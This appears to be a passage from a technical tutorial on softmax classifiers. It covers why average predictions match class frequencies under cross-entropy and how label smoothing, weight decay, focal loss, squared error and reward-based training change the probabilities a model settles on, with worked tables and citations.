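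A third requirement, that training reaches a stationary point, is the one neural networks most often fail. Wüthrich blames early stopping. The remedy proposed in the 2021 paper is to freeze the earlier layers and refit the last layer as an ordinary logistic regression, without a penalty on the intercept. Shifting only the intercept also restores the balance, but reduces the loss by less. *Autocalibration and Tweedie-Dominance for Insurance Pricing with Machine Learning* (Denuit, Charpentier and Trufin, 2021) reports that with neural networks and boosting, the sum of the fitted values can be far from the observed total. That study used losses designed for insurance claims, so it does not show how large the gap is for softmax classifiers.

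### Average predictions in trained image classifiers

In *Generalised Balanced Softmax*, Zhu, Raman and colleagues (2026) trained residual networks, a standard type of deep image classifier, with ordinary softmax and cross-entropy on long-tailed datasets, in which a few classes have many images and the rest have few. For each class, they compared the average predicted probability over the training images with the class frequency. The table gives the relative difference, averaged over the classes in each group. The imbalance is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

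| Dataset | Imbalance | Training images | Head classes | Medium classes | Tail classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT | 100 | 12,406 | +0.8% | −2.5% | −20.1% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 10 | 19,573 | +6.4% | −5.3% | −29.4% |
| CIFAR-100-LT | 100 | 10,847 | +3.8% | −17.7% | −71.6% |
| ImageNet-LT | 256 | 115,846 | +0.5% | −1.5% | −12.9% |

At a stationary point with free biases, every difference in this table would be zero. The differences are close to zero for the head classes but not for the tail classes, and the shortfall is large in CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance of 100. There, the predicted probabilities for a class with ten images should sum to 10 over the training set, but with a shortfall of 71.6 per cent they sum to about 2.8. The absolute error is small because the 30 tail classes together hold only about 3 per cent of the images, and the probability missing from them is around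 two percentage points of the total.

Bhat, More and colleagues (2024) independently found the same pattern in *Prior2Posterior*, using CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance ratio of 200. Their network's average prediction over the training data was above the class frequency for head classes and below it for the others.

The match also need not hold on a dataset other than the one the network was trained on. Zhu and colleagues took a network trained on the full CIFAR-100, where every class has 500 images, and averaged its predictions over the long-tailed version with an imbalance of 100. Its average prediction for the tail classes was about four times their frequency in that version. This is consistent with the bias equation, which applies to the network's average over the balanced dataset it was trained on.

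### Why the measured averages miss

Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to the soft probabilities that trained networks produce. They observe that a network's averages would equal the class frequencies if it gave every training image a probability of 1 for its correct class, and that softer predictions can deviate. Softness alone can't explain the gap, because the constant model's predictions are also soft and match the frequencies exactly. Zhu and colleagues also show that the network trained on ImageNet-LT is less confident about the correct class when that class has few images, and they work out when this lower confidence would produce the pattern in the table. Their analysis describes the direction of the errors but doesn't explain why training didn't adjust the biases enough to make the averages match.

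Bhat and colleagues suggest overfitting and imperfect optimisation as causes of the gap. Overfitting is unlikely to cause a gap on the training data itself, since a network that had memorised every label would match the class frequencies perfectly. Imperfect optimisation is a more plausible cause.

The training setup that Zhu and colleagues describe makes incomplete convergence plausible. For CIFAR they trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and used a learning rate of 0.001 for the last 20, a hundredth of the initial value. The bias of a class with ten images and a 71.6 per cent shortfall has an average gradient of about 0.0007, because the class makes up so little of the data. Even with the momentum they used, which effectively makes each step about ten times as large, the bias would rise by roughly 0.01 over those 20 epochs, while closing the gap would take a rise of about 1.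 The weights can also raise the class's logit and may do so faster, so this calculation gives reason to suspect slow convergence but doesn't establish it.

Data augmentation could also produce a gap. The networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, with altered colours as well on ImageNet-LT. The bias equation applies only to the average over these altered images, and a network may give different probabilities to the clean originals.

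Batch normalisation, which residual networks use to rescale their internal signals, raises a similar problem. During training it uses statistics from the current mini-batch, and afterwards it normally uses fixed running averages. The same image can therefore get different probabilities during and after training, and the bias equation applies only to the probabilities computed during training. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether they averaged over augmented or clean images, or which mode of batch normalisation they used.

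They also applied weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters toward zero, but did not state whether it covered the biases. A penalty on the biases alone would push the averages the other way, because head classes tend to need positive biases and tail classes negative ones. Pulling both toward zero would lower the average prediction for head classes and raise it for tail classes.

Averaging the predictions over augmented images, with batch normalisation in training mode, would narrow down the causes of the gap, because the average would then cover the same kind of inputs and outputs as the training loss did. If the gap disappeared, augmentation or batch normalisation would be responsible. If it remained, the most likely explanation would be that the biases were still changing when training stopped.

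## Matching frequencies for each input in flexible models

A softmax regression with an indicator for emails from unknown senders matches the spam rate among those emails. If we add indicators for smaller and smaller groups, until each group contains a single distinct input, the model matches the class frequencies for every input separately. The model is then a lookup table with a separate set of K logits for each distinct input. This is the simplest flexible model, meaning one that can assign any probabilities to an input regardless of what it assigns to the others.

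### One constant model per input

Suppose input x occurs n_x times among the N training examples. Sorting the examples by input turns the average loss into a weighted sum:

average loss = sum over inputs x of (n_x / N) × (average loss on the examples with input x)

On the n_x examples with input x, the table gives the same probabilities every time. It is a constant model for those examples, whose class frequencies are q(k|x) rather than π_k. The split into entropy and divergence therefore applies to each input:

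average loss on x = H(q(·|x)) + KL(q(·|x)‖p(·|x))

where the dot stands for the whole list of classes. This is lowest when p(k|x) = q(k|x) for every class. Because the logits for x affect no other input, the table can reach the minimum for all inputs at once.

The gradient of the average loss with respect to the logit of class k for input x is (n_x / N)(p(k|x) − q(k|x)), where n_x is the number of the N training examples that have input x, p(k|x) is the model's probability for class k, and q(k|x) is the frequency of class k among those n_x examples. The factor n_x / N doesn't change where the gradient is zero, but it affects how quickly training gets there. For the same error, an input that makes up half of the data has a gradient 500 times as large as one that makes up a thousandth, so training fits common inputs first.

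Suppose the 100 photos of 70 shirts, 20 coats and 10 bags from the earlier example contain only two distinct pictures, a and b, each occurring 50 times. Both are blurry enough that copies of the same picture can have different labels.

| Input | Shirt | Coat | Bag | Flexible model's probabilities | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 45 | 4 | 1 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.3751 |
| b | 25 | 16 | 9 | 0.50, 0.32, 0.18 | 1.0199 |
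| Both | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 (average) | 0.6975 |

The probabilities average to the class frequencies, as they must, and the loss falls from the constant model's 0.8018 to 0.6975. Accuracy stays at 70 out of 100 because both models give "shirt" the highest probability for both pictures. The gain comes entirely from the probabilities, since the flexible model is more confident about a and less confident about b.

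A neural network shares its parameters between inputs, so its outputs at a stationary point need not match the class frequencies for each input. The slope for each parameter is the sum of the errors p(k|x) − q(k|x) over all inputs and classes, each multiplied by n_x / N and by the parameter's effect on that logit. If small changes to the parameters can move the logits of every input independently, all these sums can be zero only if every error is zero. Otherwise errors on different inputs can cancel, as in the logistic model with three inputs, where errors of +0.2, −0.4 and +0.2 satisfied both equations.

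### The information in the input

The difference between the two losses, 0.1043, is the mutual information between the input and the label. It measures how much knowing the input reduces uncertainty about the label, and it depends only on the data. It is also the average divergence of the conditional frequencies from the class frequencies, which is 0.1207 for a and 0.0880 for b. It would be zero if both pictures had the same label frequencies, and it would equal H(π), 0.8018, if the picture always determined the label.

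Writing I for the mutual information, the loss of any model on this data is

average loss = H(π) − I + average over the data of KL(q(·|x)‖p(·|x))

The gap between H(π) and a model's loss is thus the amount of information about the label that the model uses. A model with a loss of 0.75 uses 0.0518 of the available 0.1043, or about half. Since the labels fix H(π), lowering the loss raises this amount equally. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, list maximising mutual information alongside maximum likelihood among the accepted interpretations of cross-entropy training, and credit the mutual-information interpretation to Bridle and others.

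### Posterior probabilities

The posterior probability of a class is its probability given the input. By Bayes' rule, it equals the overall probability of the class times the probability of the input within that class, divided by the overall probability of the input. Conventional classifiers around 1990 estimated these factors separately, for example by fitting a bell curve to the inputs of each class. Several researchers of the time showed that a neural network trained on one-hot labels estimates the posterior directly.

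Hampshire and Pearlmutter (1990), in *Equivalence Proofs for Multi-Layer Perceptron Classifiers and the Bayesian Discriminant Function*, proved this by grouping examples by input in the same way, calling each distinct input a prototype. Instead of a softmax, their networks had a separate output between 0 and 1 for each class, with a two-class cross-entropy on each. As the number of independent examples grows, the label frequencies for each prototype approach the true probabilities, and so do the outputs that minimise the loss. Squared error has the same minimum, but losses that raise the error to any other power do not. With the fourth power, the loss is lowest at an output of about 0.675 when the true probability is 0.9.

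Richard and Lippmann tested how close real training gets to the minimum that such proofs identify. They generated data from distributions with known posteriors, using a single continuous input and either two or three overlapping classes, with 4,000 training examples per class. A network with one hidden layer of 24 units followed the true posterior curves closely. Its estimates were worst where inputs were rare, as the weighting by n_x / N would suggest. Its outputs summed to nearly one, although nothing in the training required it. Estimates worsened when they cut the data to 3,000 and then 1,000 examples per class, or the hidden layer to 12 and then 4 units. Squared error, cross-entropy and softmax with the log loss gave similar accuracy, but only after careful tuning of the step size.

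Richard and Lippmann also pointed out that when classes overlap, an output of 0.6 may be exactly right. Many practitioners at the time took outputs far from 0 and 1 as a sign that a network needed more training. Richard and Lippmann proposed comparing the average outputs with the class frequencies as a check. A large gap shows that the estimates are bad, but a small gap is only weak evidence that they are good, because a model that swaps its outputs for two photos still has the same averages.

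### Inputs that occur only once

Hampshire and Pearlmutter acknowledged that it is hard to imagine drawing exactly the same input twice, even in a large training set. Their proof therefore used each prototype to represent a region of similar inputs in which the class probabilities are practically constant. They assumed a limited number of such regions, and gave a fractal coastline as an example where this assumption fails, because land and sea interlock at every scale.

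The training loss groups two examples only if their inputs are identical. When every input is unique, each q(k|x) is a one-hot label with zero entropy, so the lowest possible loss is zero and the mutual information measured on the training set equals H(π). For 100 different photos, the lowest possible loss would be zero even if the 70 shirt, 20 coat and 10 bag labels were assigned at random.

A lookup table has no stationary point when each input appears with only one label. A photo labelled "shirt" never appears with the label "coat" or "bag", so the logits for those classes fall for as long as training continues.

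For models with shared weights, the corresponding condition is separability. A dataset is linearly separable if some setting of a softmax regression's weights classifies every example correctly, in which case scaling up those weights keeps lowering the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) gives a short proof that the gradient is then never zero at finite weights. From any starting point, a small move in the direction of the separating weights lowers the loss on every example, so the slope in that direction is a sum of negative numbers and cannot be zero. Linear regression, by contrast, reaches a perfect fit at finite weights when one exists.

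Models with many parameters can often separate their training data. A linear classifier can do so for any labels if it has at least as many independent features as training examples.

On such data the average prediction still approaches the class frequencies, but trivially, because each prediction approaches its one-hot label.

A model with one weight shows the whole course. Suppose the input is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the label agrees with the sign of the input 90 per cent of the time. The training set has just two examples, a positive one at +1 and a negative one at −1. The model gives a positive label the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−wx)). Starting from w = 0 with a learning rate of 1, gradient descent produces this:

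| Steps | Weight w | Probability of the training label | Training loss | Expected loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.906 | 0.099 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 4.59 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.469 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 0.921 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.000001 | 1.382 |

The true probability is 0.9, and the model's predicted probability passes it between the ninth and tenth steps. After that, the weight w grows by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, each time the number of steps increases a hundredfold. The loss on new data rises with w, because one new example in ten has the label to which the model gives a low probability, and the loss on each of these examples is about w.

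### How fast the logits grow

The margin m is the correct class's logit minus the log-sum-exp of the other logits. Once m is large, the gradient on the correct logit is about exp(−m) in size. If m grows at that rate, exp(m) grows at a constant rate, so m grows like the logarithm of the number of steps.

Soudry and colleagues proved this for linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on separable data. After t steps the weights are ŵ log t plus a remainder that stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ points in the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from its closest training examples. Those examples determine the direction because gradients shrink exponentially with the margin, so after long training only the examples with the smallest margins still contribute. The loss falls roughly as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t.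 They also proved a version for softmax and cross-entropy with any number of classes.

They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, without any penalty on the weights:

| Epoch | Norm of the weights | Training loss | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 1.01 | 8.92% |
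| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 1.18 | 8.9% |

As training continued, the network made fewer mistakes, but its probabilities fit the validation labels less well. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise against using validation loss to decide when to stop training. That advice is sound if only the predicted class matters, but for someone who needs the probabilities, the rise in validation loss means the model got worse.

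The theorem for linear classifiers doesn't cover this network, and much later work has tried to extend it. Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, extended the result to a broad class of deep networks, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Each network has an order M, meaning that doubling all the parameters multiplies the output by roughly 2 to the power M. The norm of the parameters grows as the M-th root of log t, so the output still grows like log t, and the parameters converge in direction. The proof covers two classes and an exponential loss, which is nearly the same as cross-entropy when margins are large. It applies only once the training loss is small enough, and it doesn't show whether a given network reaches that point.

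The choice of optimiser can change the direction of the learned weights. Li, Tang and Zou (2026, *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient*) studied linear classifiers trained with multi-class cross-entropy, using methods that normalise the size of each step. With momentum, training in small batches reaches nearly the maximum margin, under a measure that depends on the method. They also found a dataset on which mini-batch training without momentum fails.

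In practice, the growth runs into the limits of computer arithmetic. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, show that standard code in 32-bit precision rounds the loss to exactly zero once the margin passes about 16.6, when the model gives all the wrong classes together a probability of about 6 in 100 million. The gradient on the correct logit also rounds to zero, but the gradients on the other logits don't, so the gradient's entries no longer sum to zero as those of p − y should. In one of their experiments, a network learning modular arithmetic hit this limit after about 1,250 steps, and its test accuracy dropped from 61 to 23 per cent. With corrected code, test accuracy rose to 85 per cent.

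Barron and colleagues used Adam-type optimisers, which divide each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient plus a small constant ε. They also found that with weight decay, the margin levelled off near log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε of 10⁻⁸. Without weight decay, it kept rising. In both cases, the logits reflect the training settings, not how often each label occurs for similar inputs.

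### How real networks stay near population frequencies

If unlimited flexibility and unlimited training led every network to certainty, nobody could use their probabilities. Three features of ordinary training work against it.

One is that people stop training early. In the example with one weight, stopping after nine or ten steps gives almost the true probability of 0.9. The training loss keeps falling smoothly past that point, so finding it requires held-out data.

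Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, proved that this holds more generally for logistic regression with more features than examples and noisy labels that follow a logistic model. With a well-chosen stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the sample grows. If training continues indefinitely, the expected loss on new data goes to infinity, and the average squared gap between predicted and true probabilities stays above a fixed positive value. Early stopping helps because gradient descent starting from zero reaches a low loss while its weights are still small. Its path stays close to the path of solutions with a penalty on squared weights. At matching points, the two sets of weights differ in direction by at most 45 degrees and in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415.

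The stopping time in their theorem depends on the true parameters, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows what the best stopping time can achieve. Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021), in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, obtained a similar result for shallow neural networks on two-class data without assuming a logistic model.

Wu and colleagues also describe problems in which fitting every training label badly hurts accuracy, whereas the CIFAR-10 network became more accurate after doing so. The amount of label noise probably explains the difference. Most CIFAR-10 photos have one obvious label, so fitting them all does little harm to the network's decisions. In Wu and colleagues' setting, a substantial share of the labels go against the more probable class, so a model that fits them all learns to predict the less probable class for those inputs.

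Shared parameters also keep a network from becoming certain. If a network can't tell a group of photos apart, it must give them all the same probabilities, and its loss is lowest when those probabilities match the label frequencies in the group. This is why Richard and Lippmann's simulations worked. Their inputs were continuous, so practically every one was unique, and a lookup table would have learned only zeros and ones. But a network with 24 hidden units has about a hundred parameters for the two-class problem, far too few to fit 8,000 separate labels. It had to fit a smooth curve instead, and the smooth curve with the lowest loss lies near the local share of each class.

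More data makes this constraint tighter. In the example with one weight, the model can separate the training set only if no label contradicts the others. The chance of drawing no exception is 81 per cent with two examples, 35 per cent with ten and about 0.003 per cent with a hundred. Once there are exceptions, the loss reaches its minimum at a finite weight. If 88 labels out of 100 agree with the sign of the input, the trained model gives the agreeing label a probability of 0.88. *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms* (2026) proves more generally that, for linear classifiers with a fixed number of features and noisy labels, the chance that the data is separable falls exponentially with the number of examples. The result doesn't cover models that grow along with the data. Hampshire and Pearlmutter warned in 1990 that a network with ample capacity and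 too few examples will learn the inaccurate frequencies of its sample, and that a smaller network may then do better on new data.

Large datasets also reduce the sampling error in the frequencies. For picture a, with its "shirt" share of 0.9, the typical error is about four percentage points with 50 occurrences and 0.4 points with 5,000.

With enough data, training can also stop after a single pass, and then even inputs that occur only once move the model toward the right probabilities on average. Suppose a photo occurs once and has a true 60 per cent chance of the label "shirt". Before the model has seen the photo, its label is effectively a random draw. If the model gives "shirt" a probability of p, the expected gradient on the shirt logit is 0.6(p − 1) + 0.4p = p − 0.6. Training on the photo therefore moves p toward 0.6 on average, although the frequency of "shirt" for that photo in the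 data is 0 or 1. On a second pass, the photo has the same label, which the model has already moved toward, so from then on training moves p toward 0 or 1 to match that label.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, use dataset size to explain why some generations of networks give better probabilities than others. Earlier image classifiers were trained on small datasets until they fitted them exactly, so a low training loss didn't reliably indicate a low loss on new images, and their probabilities were often too extreme. Newer models train on so much data that the two losses nearly coincide, and many language models see their training text only once. Repeated text is an exception. If a web crawl contains the same passage hundreds of times, the model sees the same next token after the same words each time and learns a frequency of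 1 for that token.

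## Losses and penalties that change what the model settles on

Plain cross-entropy brings the constant model's outputs to the class frequencies. Many training recipes change the labels, add a penalty or use another loss, and most of these changes alter where the model settles. The table shows where the constant model settles on the dataset of 70 shirts, 20 coats and 10 bags when we make one change at a time.

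| Training objective | Shirt | Coat | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 0.663 | 0.213 | 0.123 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on the biases, λ = 0.1 | 0.620 | 0.223 | 0.157 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.535 | 0.293 | 0.172 |
| Squared error | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The model only approaches the values in the last row, because softmax cannot output exactly 0 or 1. Class weights and resampling also change the outputs the model settles on, because they change the effective class frequencies in the loss.

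### Label smoothing

Label smoothing replaces each one-hot label with a mixture: a share 1 − ε of the original label, and a share ε spread evenly over all K classes. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the label of a shirt photo becomes (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The gradient is still the prediction minus the label, so its average for the constant model is zero at

p_k = (1 − ε)π_k + ε/K

For shirts this gives 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.033 = 0.663. Every class moves a tenth of the way toward 1/3.

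The same formula gives the average prediction of any model with free biases. The shift matters most for rare classes. With 100 classes and ε = 0.1, a class with a frequency of 0.001 gets an average probability of 0.0019, almost twice its frequency.

With label smoothing, a flexible model settles at (1 − ε)q(k|x) + ε/K for each input. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) also derives this result. If ε = 0.1, there are ten classes and each photo occurs only once, the model settles at 0.91 for the recorded class and 0.01 for each of the others. The recorded class's logit then exceeds the others by log 91, or about 4.5, whereas without smoothing the gap would grow without limit. A class with no training examples also gets a finite logit, because its target is ε/K rather than zero.

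If we read the outputs of a model trained with label smoothing as probabilities, they are wrong by a known amount, and more data does not remove the error. For this reason, Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023) call this reading an inconsistent probability estimator in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*. If the model has reached the minimum of its loss, we can undo the shift by subtracting ε/K from each output and dividing the result by 1 − ε.

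Real networks do not fit every input equally well, and smoothing then has an effect that this correction cannot undo. Compared with cross-entropy, it adds a downward push of ε(q − 1/K) to the logit of the predicted class, where q is the true probability of that class. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, the push is 0.095 when the prediction is right 95 per cent of the time and 0.040 when it is right 40 per cent of the time. Training therefore lowers the model's confidence most on the inputs it is most likely to get right. Xia and colleagues found that smoothing sometimes improved accuracy but made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, both in image classifiers and in models that label every pixel of a street scene. To keep the error rate to 1 per cent on ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes, their smoothed models had to reject almost every photo.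 They note that smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention using it.

### A penalty on the biases

Suppose we add λ/2 times the sum of the squared biases to the loss. The penalty adds λb_k to the gradient on b_k, so the average gradient is zero when

p_k = π_k − λb_k

Since the p_k and the π_k both sum to one, the biases must sum to zero, so the penalty fixes the constant that could otherwise be added to every logit. The penalty lowers the probability of common classes, whose biases are positive, and raises that of rare classes.

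The solution has no formula, but it is easy to find numerically. For the photos with λ = 0.1, the biases settle at 0.80, −0.23 and −0.57, which gives the probabilities in the table. With λ = 0.01 the probabilities are 0.690, 0.202 and 0.108, and with λ = 1 they are 0.429, 0.297 and 0.274. As λ grows, each probability approaches 1/3.

In a model that uses its input, the equation holds for the average prediction. Weight decay usually adds a small multiple of each parameter to its gradient, and a typical multiplier is 0.0005. If it applies to the biases, it lowers the average probability of a class with a frequency of 0.3 and a bias of 2 by only 0.001. It raises the average probability of a class with a frequency of 0.001 and a bias of −2 by the same amount, which doubles it. A penalty that hardly changes the loss can thus greatly change the predicted frequency of a rare class. This is one reason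 to exempt the biases from weight decay if the average predictions matter.

### Focal loss

The focal loss, introduced in 2017 for detecting objects in images, multiplies the cross-entropy on each example by (1 − p_c)^γ, where p_c is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so examples the model already classifies well contribute less to the loss. With γ = 0 it is ordinary cross-entropy, and γ = 2 is a common choice.

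Take two classes, of which the rare one makes up 10 per cent of the data, and a constant model that gives the rare class the probability p. Its average focal loss with γ = 2 is

−0.1(1 − p)² log p − 0.9p² log(1 − p)

Differentiating the loss shows that the rare examples pull p up with strength 0.1 × [(1 − p)²/p − 2(1 − p) log p], and the common examples pull it down with strength 0.9 × [p²/(1 − p) − 2p log(1 − p)].

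| Probability of the rare class | Pull upward | Pull downward | Average focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.224 | 0.029 | 0.187 |
| 0.2 | 0.578 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 0.306 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 1.074 | 0.173 |

For a class that makes up 10% of the training data, focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the model predicts about 0.31, roughly three times the true frequency. Even a prediction of 0.5 has a lower focal loss than the correct 0.1. At a prediction of 0.1, the model gives each common example a probability of 0.9, so that example's loss is multiplied by 0.01, while each rare example's loss is multiplied by 0.81. The common examples therefore have little effect until the model becomes less confident in them.

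Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that the focal loss is not strictly proper for any γ above 0. They also found the general relation between the best output and the true probabilities. At the minimum, the frequency of each class is proportional to

h(p_k) = p_k / [(1 − p_k)^γ − γ(1 − p_k)^(γ−1) p_k log p_k]

In the two-class example, h(0.306) is one ninth of h(0.694), so the true shares are 0.1 and 0.9. Computing h for every class and dividing each value by the total recovers the true probabilities from the outputs without further training.

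A model that minimizes the focal loss ranks the classes in the same order as their true probabilities, so it still picks the most probable class. With two classes, the model is less confident than it should be unless the true probabilities are equal or one of them is 1. With many classes, it can be too confident when no class stands out, but any predicted probability above 0.5 is still too low.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues trained small networks on simulated data with one input and three classes, where they knew the true probabilities. The cross-entropy network's outputs followed the true curves. The focal-loss networks' outputs were far from them, but applying h corrected them almost exactly. On real photos, the correction improved the probabilities for SVHN, a large set of house-number images, but made them worse for CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to the networks fitting CIFAR-10's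 one-hot labels too closely and so never reaching the minimum that h assumes. If cross-entropy would make a network overconfident, the focal loss can therefore give better probabilities, because its own error partly cancels the overconfidence.

### Squared error and the role of the logarithm

Squared error leaves the resting point of the constant model where it was, because it is strictly proper. The route there differs. The loss is the sum of (p_k − y_k)² over the classes, and its slope with respect to the probabilities is 2(p − y). To get the slope with respect to the logits, we multiply by the derivative of softmax, which is the matrix diag(p) − pp^T:

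gradient = 2(diag(p) − pp^T)(p − y)

For the constant model, averaging the gradient over the training data replaces y with π. Entry k of the averaged gradient is then 2p_k(d_k − d̄), where d_k = p_k − π_k and d̄ is the average of the d's weighted by p. This is zero for every class only if all the d's are equal. Since the d's sum to zero, they must then all be zero, so p = π. The same argument works for each input separately in a flexible model.

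For models between these two extremes, the matrix generalizes the two-class factor p(1 − p) to any number of classes. It varies with the input, so the average prediction need not match the class frequencies, even with free biases.

Squared error gives small gradients where softmax is flat, because it lacks the logarithm that cancels this flatness in cross-entropy. Suppose a model gives a bag photo the probabilities 0.98 for shirt, 0.01 for coat and 0.01 for bag. The gradient with respect to the logits is (0.98, 0.01, −0.99) for cross-entropy and about (0.058, −0.019, −0.039) for squared error. Training on squared error even raises the coat logit, because squared error penalises one large wrong probability more than two smaller ones.

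Any strictly proper loss brings a constant model to the class frequencies π and a flexible model to the conditional frequencies q(k|x), whatever function produces the probabilities. The gradient p − y requires the logarithm and softmax together, and so does the resulting match between average predictions and class frequencies in a model with biases.

Changing softmax instead of the logarithm has the same effect. Suppose a model squares its logits and divides each square by their sum, so that p_k = z_k² / (z_1² + … + z_K²), and trains with cross-entropy. The slope of the loss with respect to z_k is (2/z_k)(p_k − y_k). The constant model still settles at π, since z_k is the same on every example. In a model that sees its input, the factor 2/z_k varies between examples, and the average prediction no longer has to match the class frequencies.

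### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its outputs and scoring them. For a classifier, we can show it a photo, draw one class from its predicted probabilities, and give a reward of 1 if the class is correct and 0 if not. The expected reward is p_c, the probability the classifier gives to the correct class, so maximising the reward is the same as minimising 1 − p_c. This is the improper loss whose best prediction puts all the probability on the most common class.

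Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the slope of the expected reward with respect to each logit:

slope for z_k = p_k(r_k − average reward)

where r_k is the expected reward for answering k. In the constant model r_k is π_k, because the answer "shirt" is right for 70 photos in 100. If the model's probabilities equal the class frequencies, its average reward is 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54. The slopes are then 0.112 for shirts, −0.068 for coats and −0.044 for bags. The point where cross-entropy comes to rest is not a resting point for the reward, and training moves on toward answering "shirt" every time, which earns 0.7.

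Mei and colleagues proved that exact gradient steps reach the best answer if there is one free logit per class. Starting from equal probabilities with a learning rate of 0.4, the gap to the best reward after t steps is at most 5K²/t for K classes, or 45/t for three. A model with fewer free parameters has no such guarantee. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with only two weights and four answers worth 9, 8, 7 and 6. From some starting points, training gets stuck on the answer worth 8. Cross-entropy loss is convex in this kind of model, so training on it does not get stuck this way.

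Practitioners often add an entropy bonus, which keeps some probability on every answer. The best probabilities are then proportional to exp(r_k/τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus. With τ = 0.4, the constant model settles at 0.662, 0.190 and 0.148, close but not equal to the class frequencies. No τ gives an exact match, because matching the ratio of shirts to coats requires a τ of about 0.40, while matching the ratio of coats to bags requires about 0.14.

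Changing the size of the reward does bring the model's outputs back to the class frequencies. In the table below, p_k is the probability the model gave to the class it sampled, and training treats p_k as a constant when computing the gradient.

| Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Equivalent loss | Constant model settles at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | One minus the probability of the correct class | The most common class |
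| 1 − p_k | −p_k | Half the squared error | π |
| 1/p_k | 0 | Cross-entropy | π |

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives the last row for language models. A model rarely samples a class it gives little probability, and dividing the reward by that probability exactly offsets this. A correct "bag" at p = 0.1 gets a reward of 10, and a correct "shirt" at p = 0.7 gets about 1.4. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the labels are known, training directly on a proper loss reaches the same optimum as a calibration reward, without the noise that sampling adds.

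### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Pretraining with cross-entropy pulls a language model toward the frequencies of its training text. Later training with a reward for correct answers pulls it toward whichever answers get the most reward. The probability the model gives an answer then no longer estimates how often that answer follows such a prompt in the text. The two stages lead to the same probabilities only where one answer is always right and the model can tell which.

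In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to multiply 50 numbers, each +1 or −1. A quarter of the training examples wrote out every running product, and the rest gave only the final answer. The long form is easy to learn, but giving the answer in one step is extremely hard. After pretraining, the models matched the proportions in the data, writing long, correct answers a quarter of the time and short guesses otherwise. Sampled answers were therefore right 62.5 per cent of the time (25 per cent plus half of the remaining 75). When the models always chose the most probable next token, they gave short answers and did no better than chance, even after more than ten million examples.

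The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent within a small number of updates, and the answers grew from one step to 50. In STaR, one of the algorithms they used, this happens because the model samples answers and then trains only on the correct ones, with ordinary next-token prediction. All the long answers are correct but only half of the short ones are, so long answers go from 25 per cent of the samples to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.375), or 40 per cent, of the new training data. If the model matches that share, the next rounds bring it to 57 and then 73 per cent. The model still matches the frequencies in its training data at every round, but that data now consists of its own correct answers. The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics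 problems.

When several answers are equally good, it is less clear what happens to the balance between them. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the model inevitably collapses onto one or a few of them because the slope contains the factor p_k. If two equally good answers have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, the first gets twice the push, so its lead grows. However, the push shrinks as the model stops giving bad answers, because r_k minus the average reward goes to zero, so the drift becomes very slow. They propose dividing each reward by the probability of the answer, which leads to probabilities proportional to the rewards.

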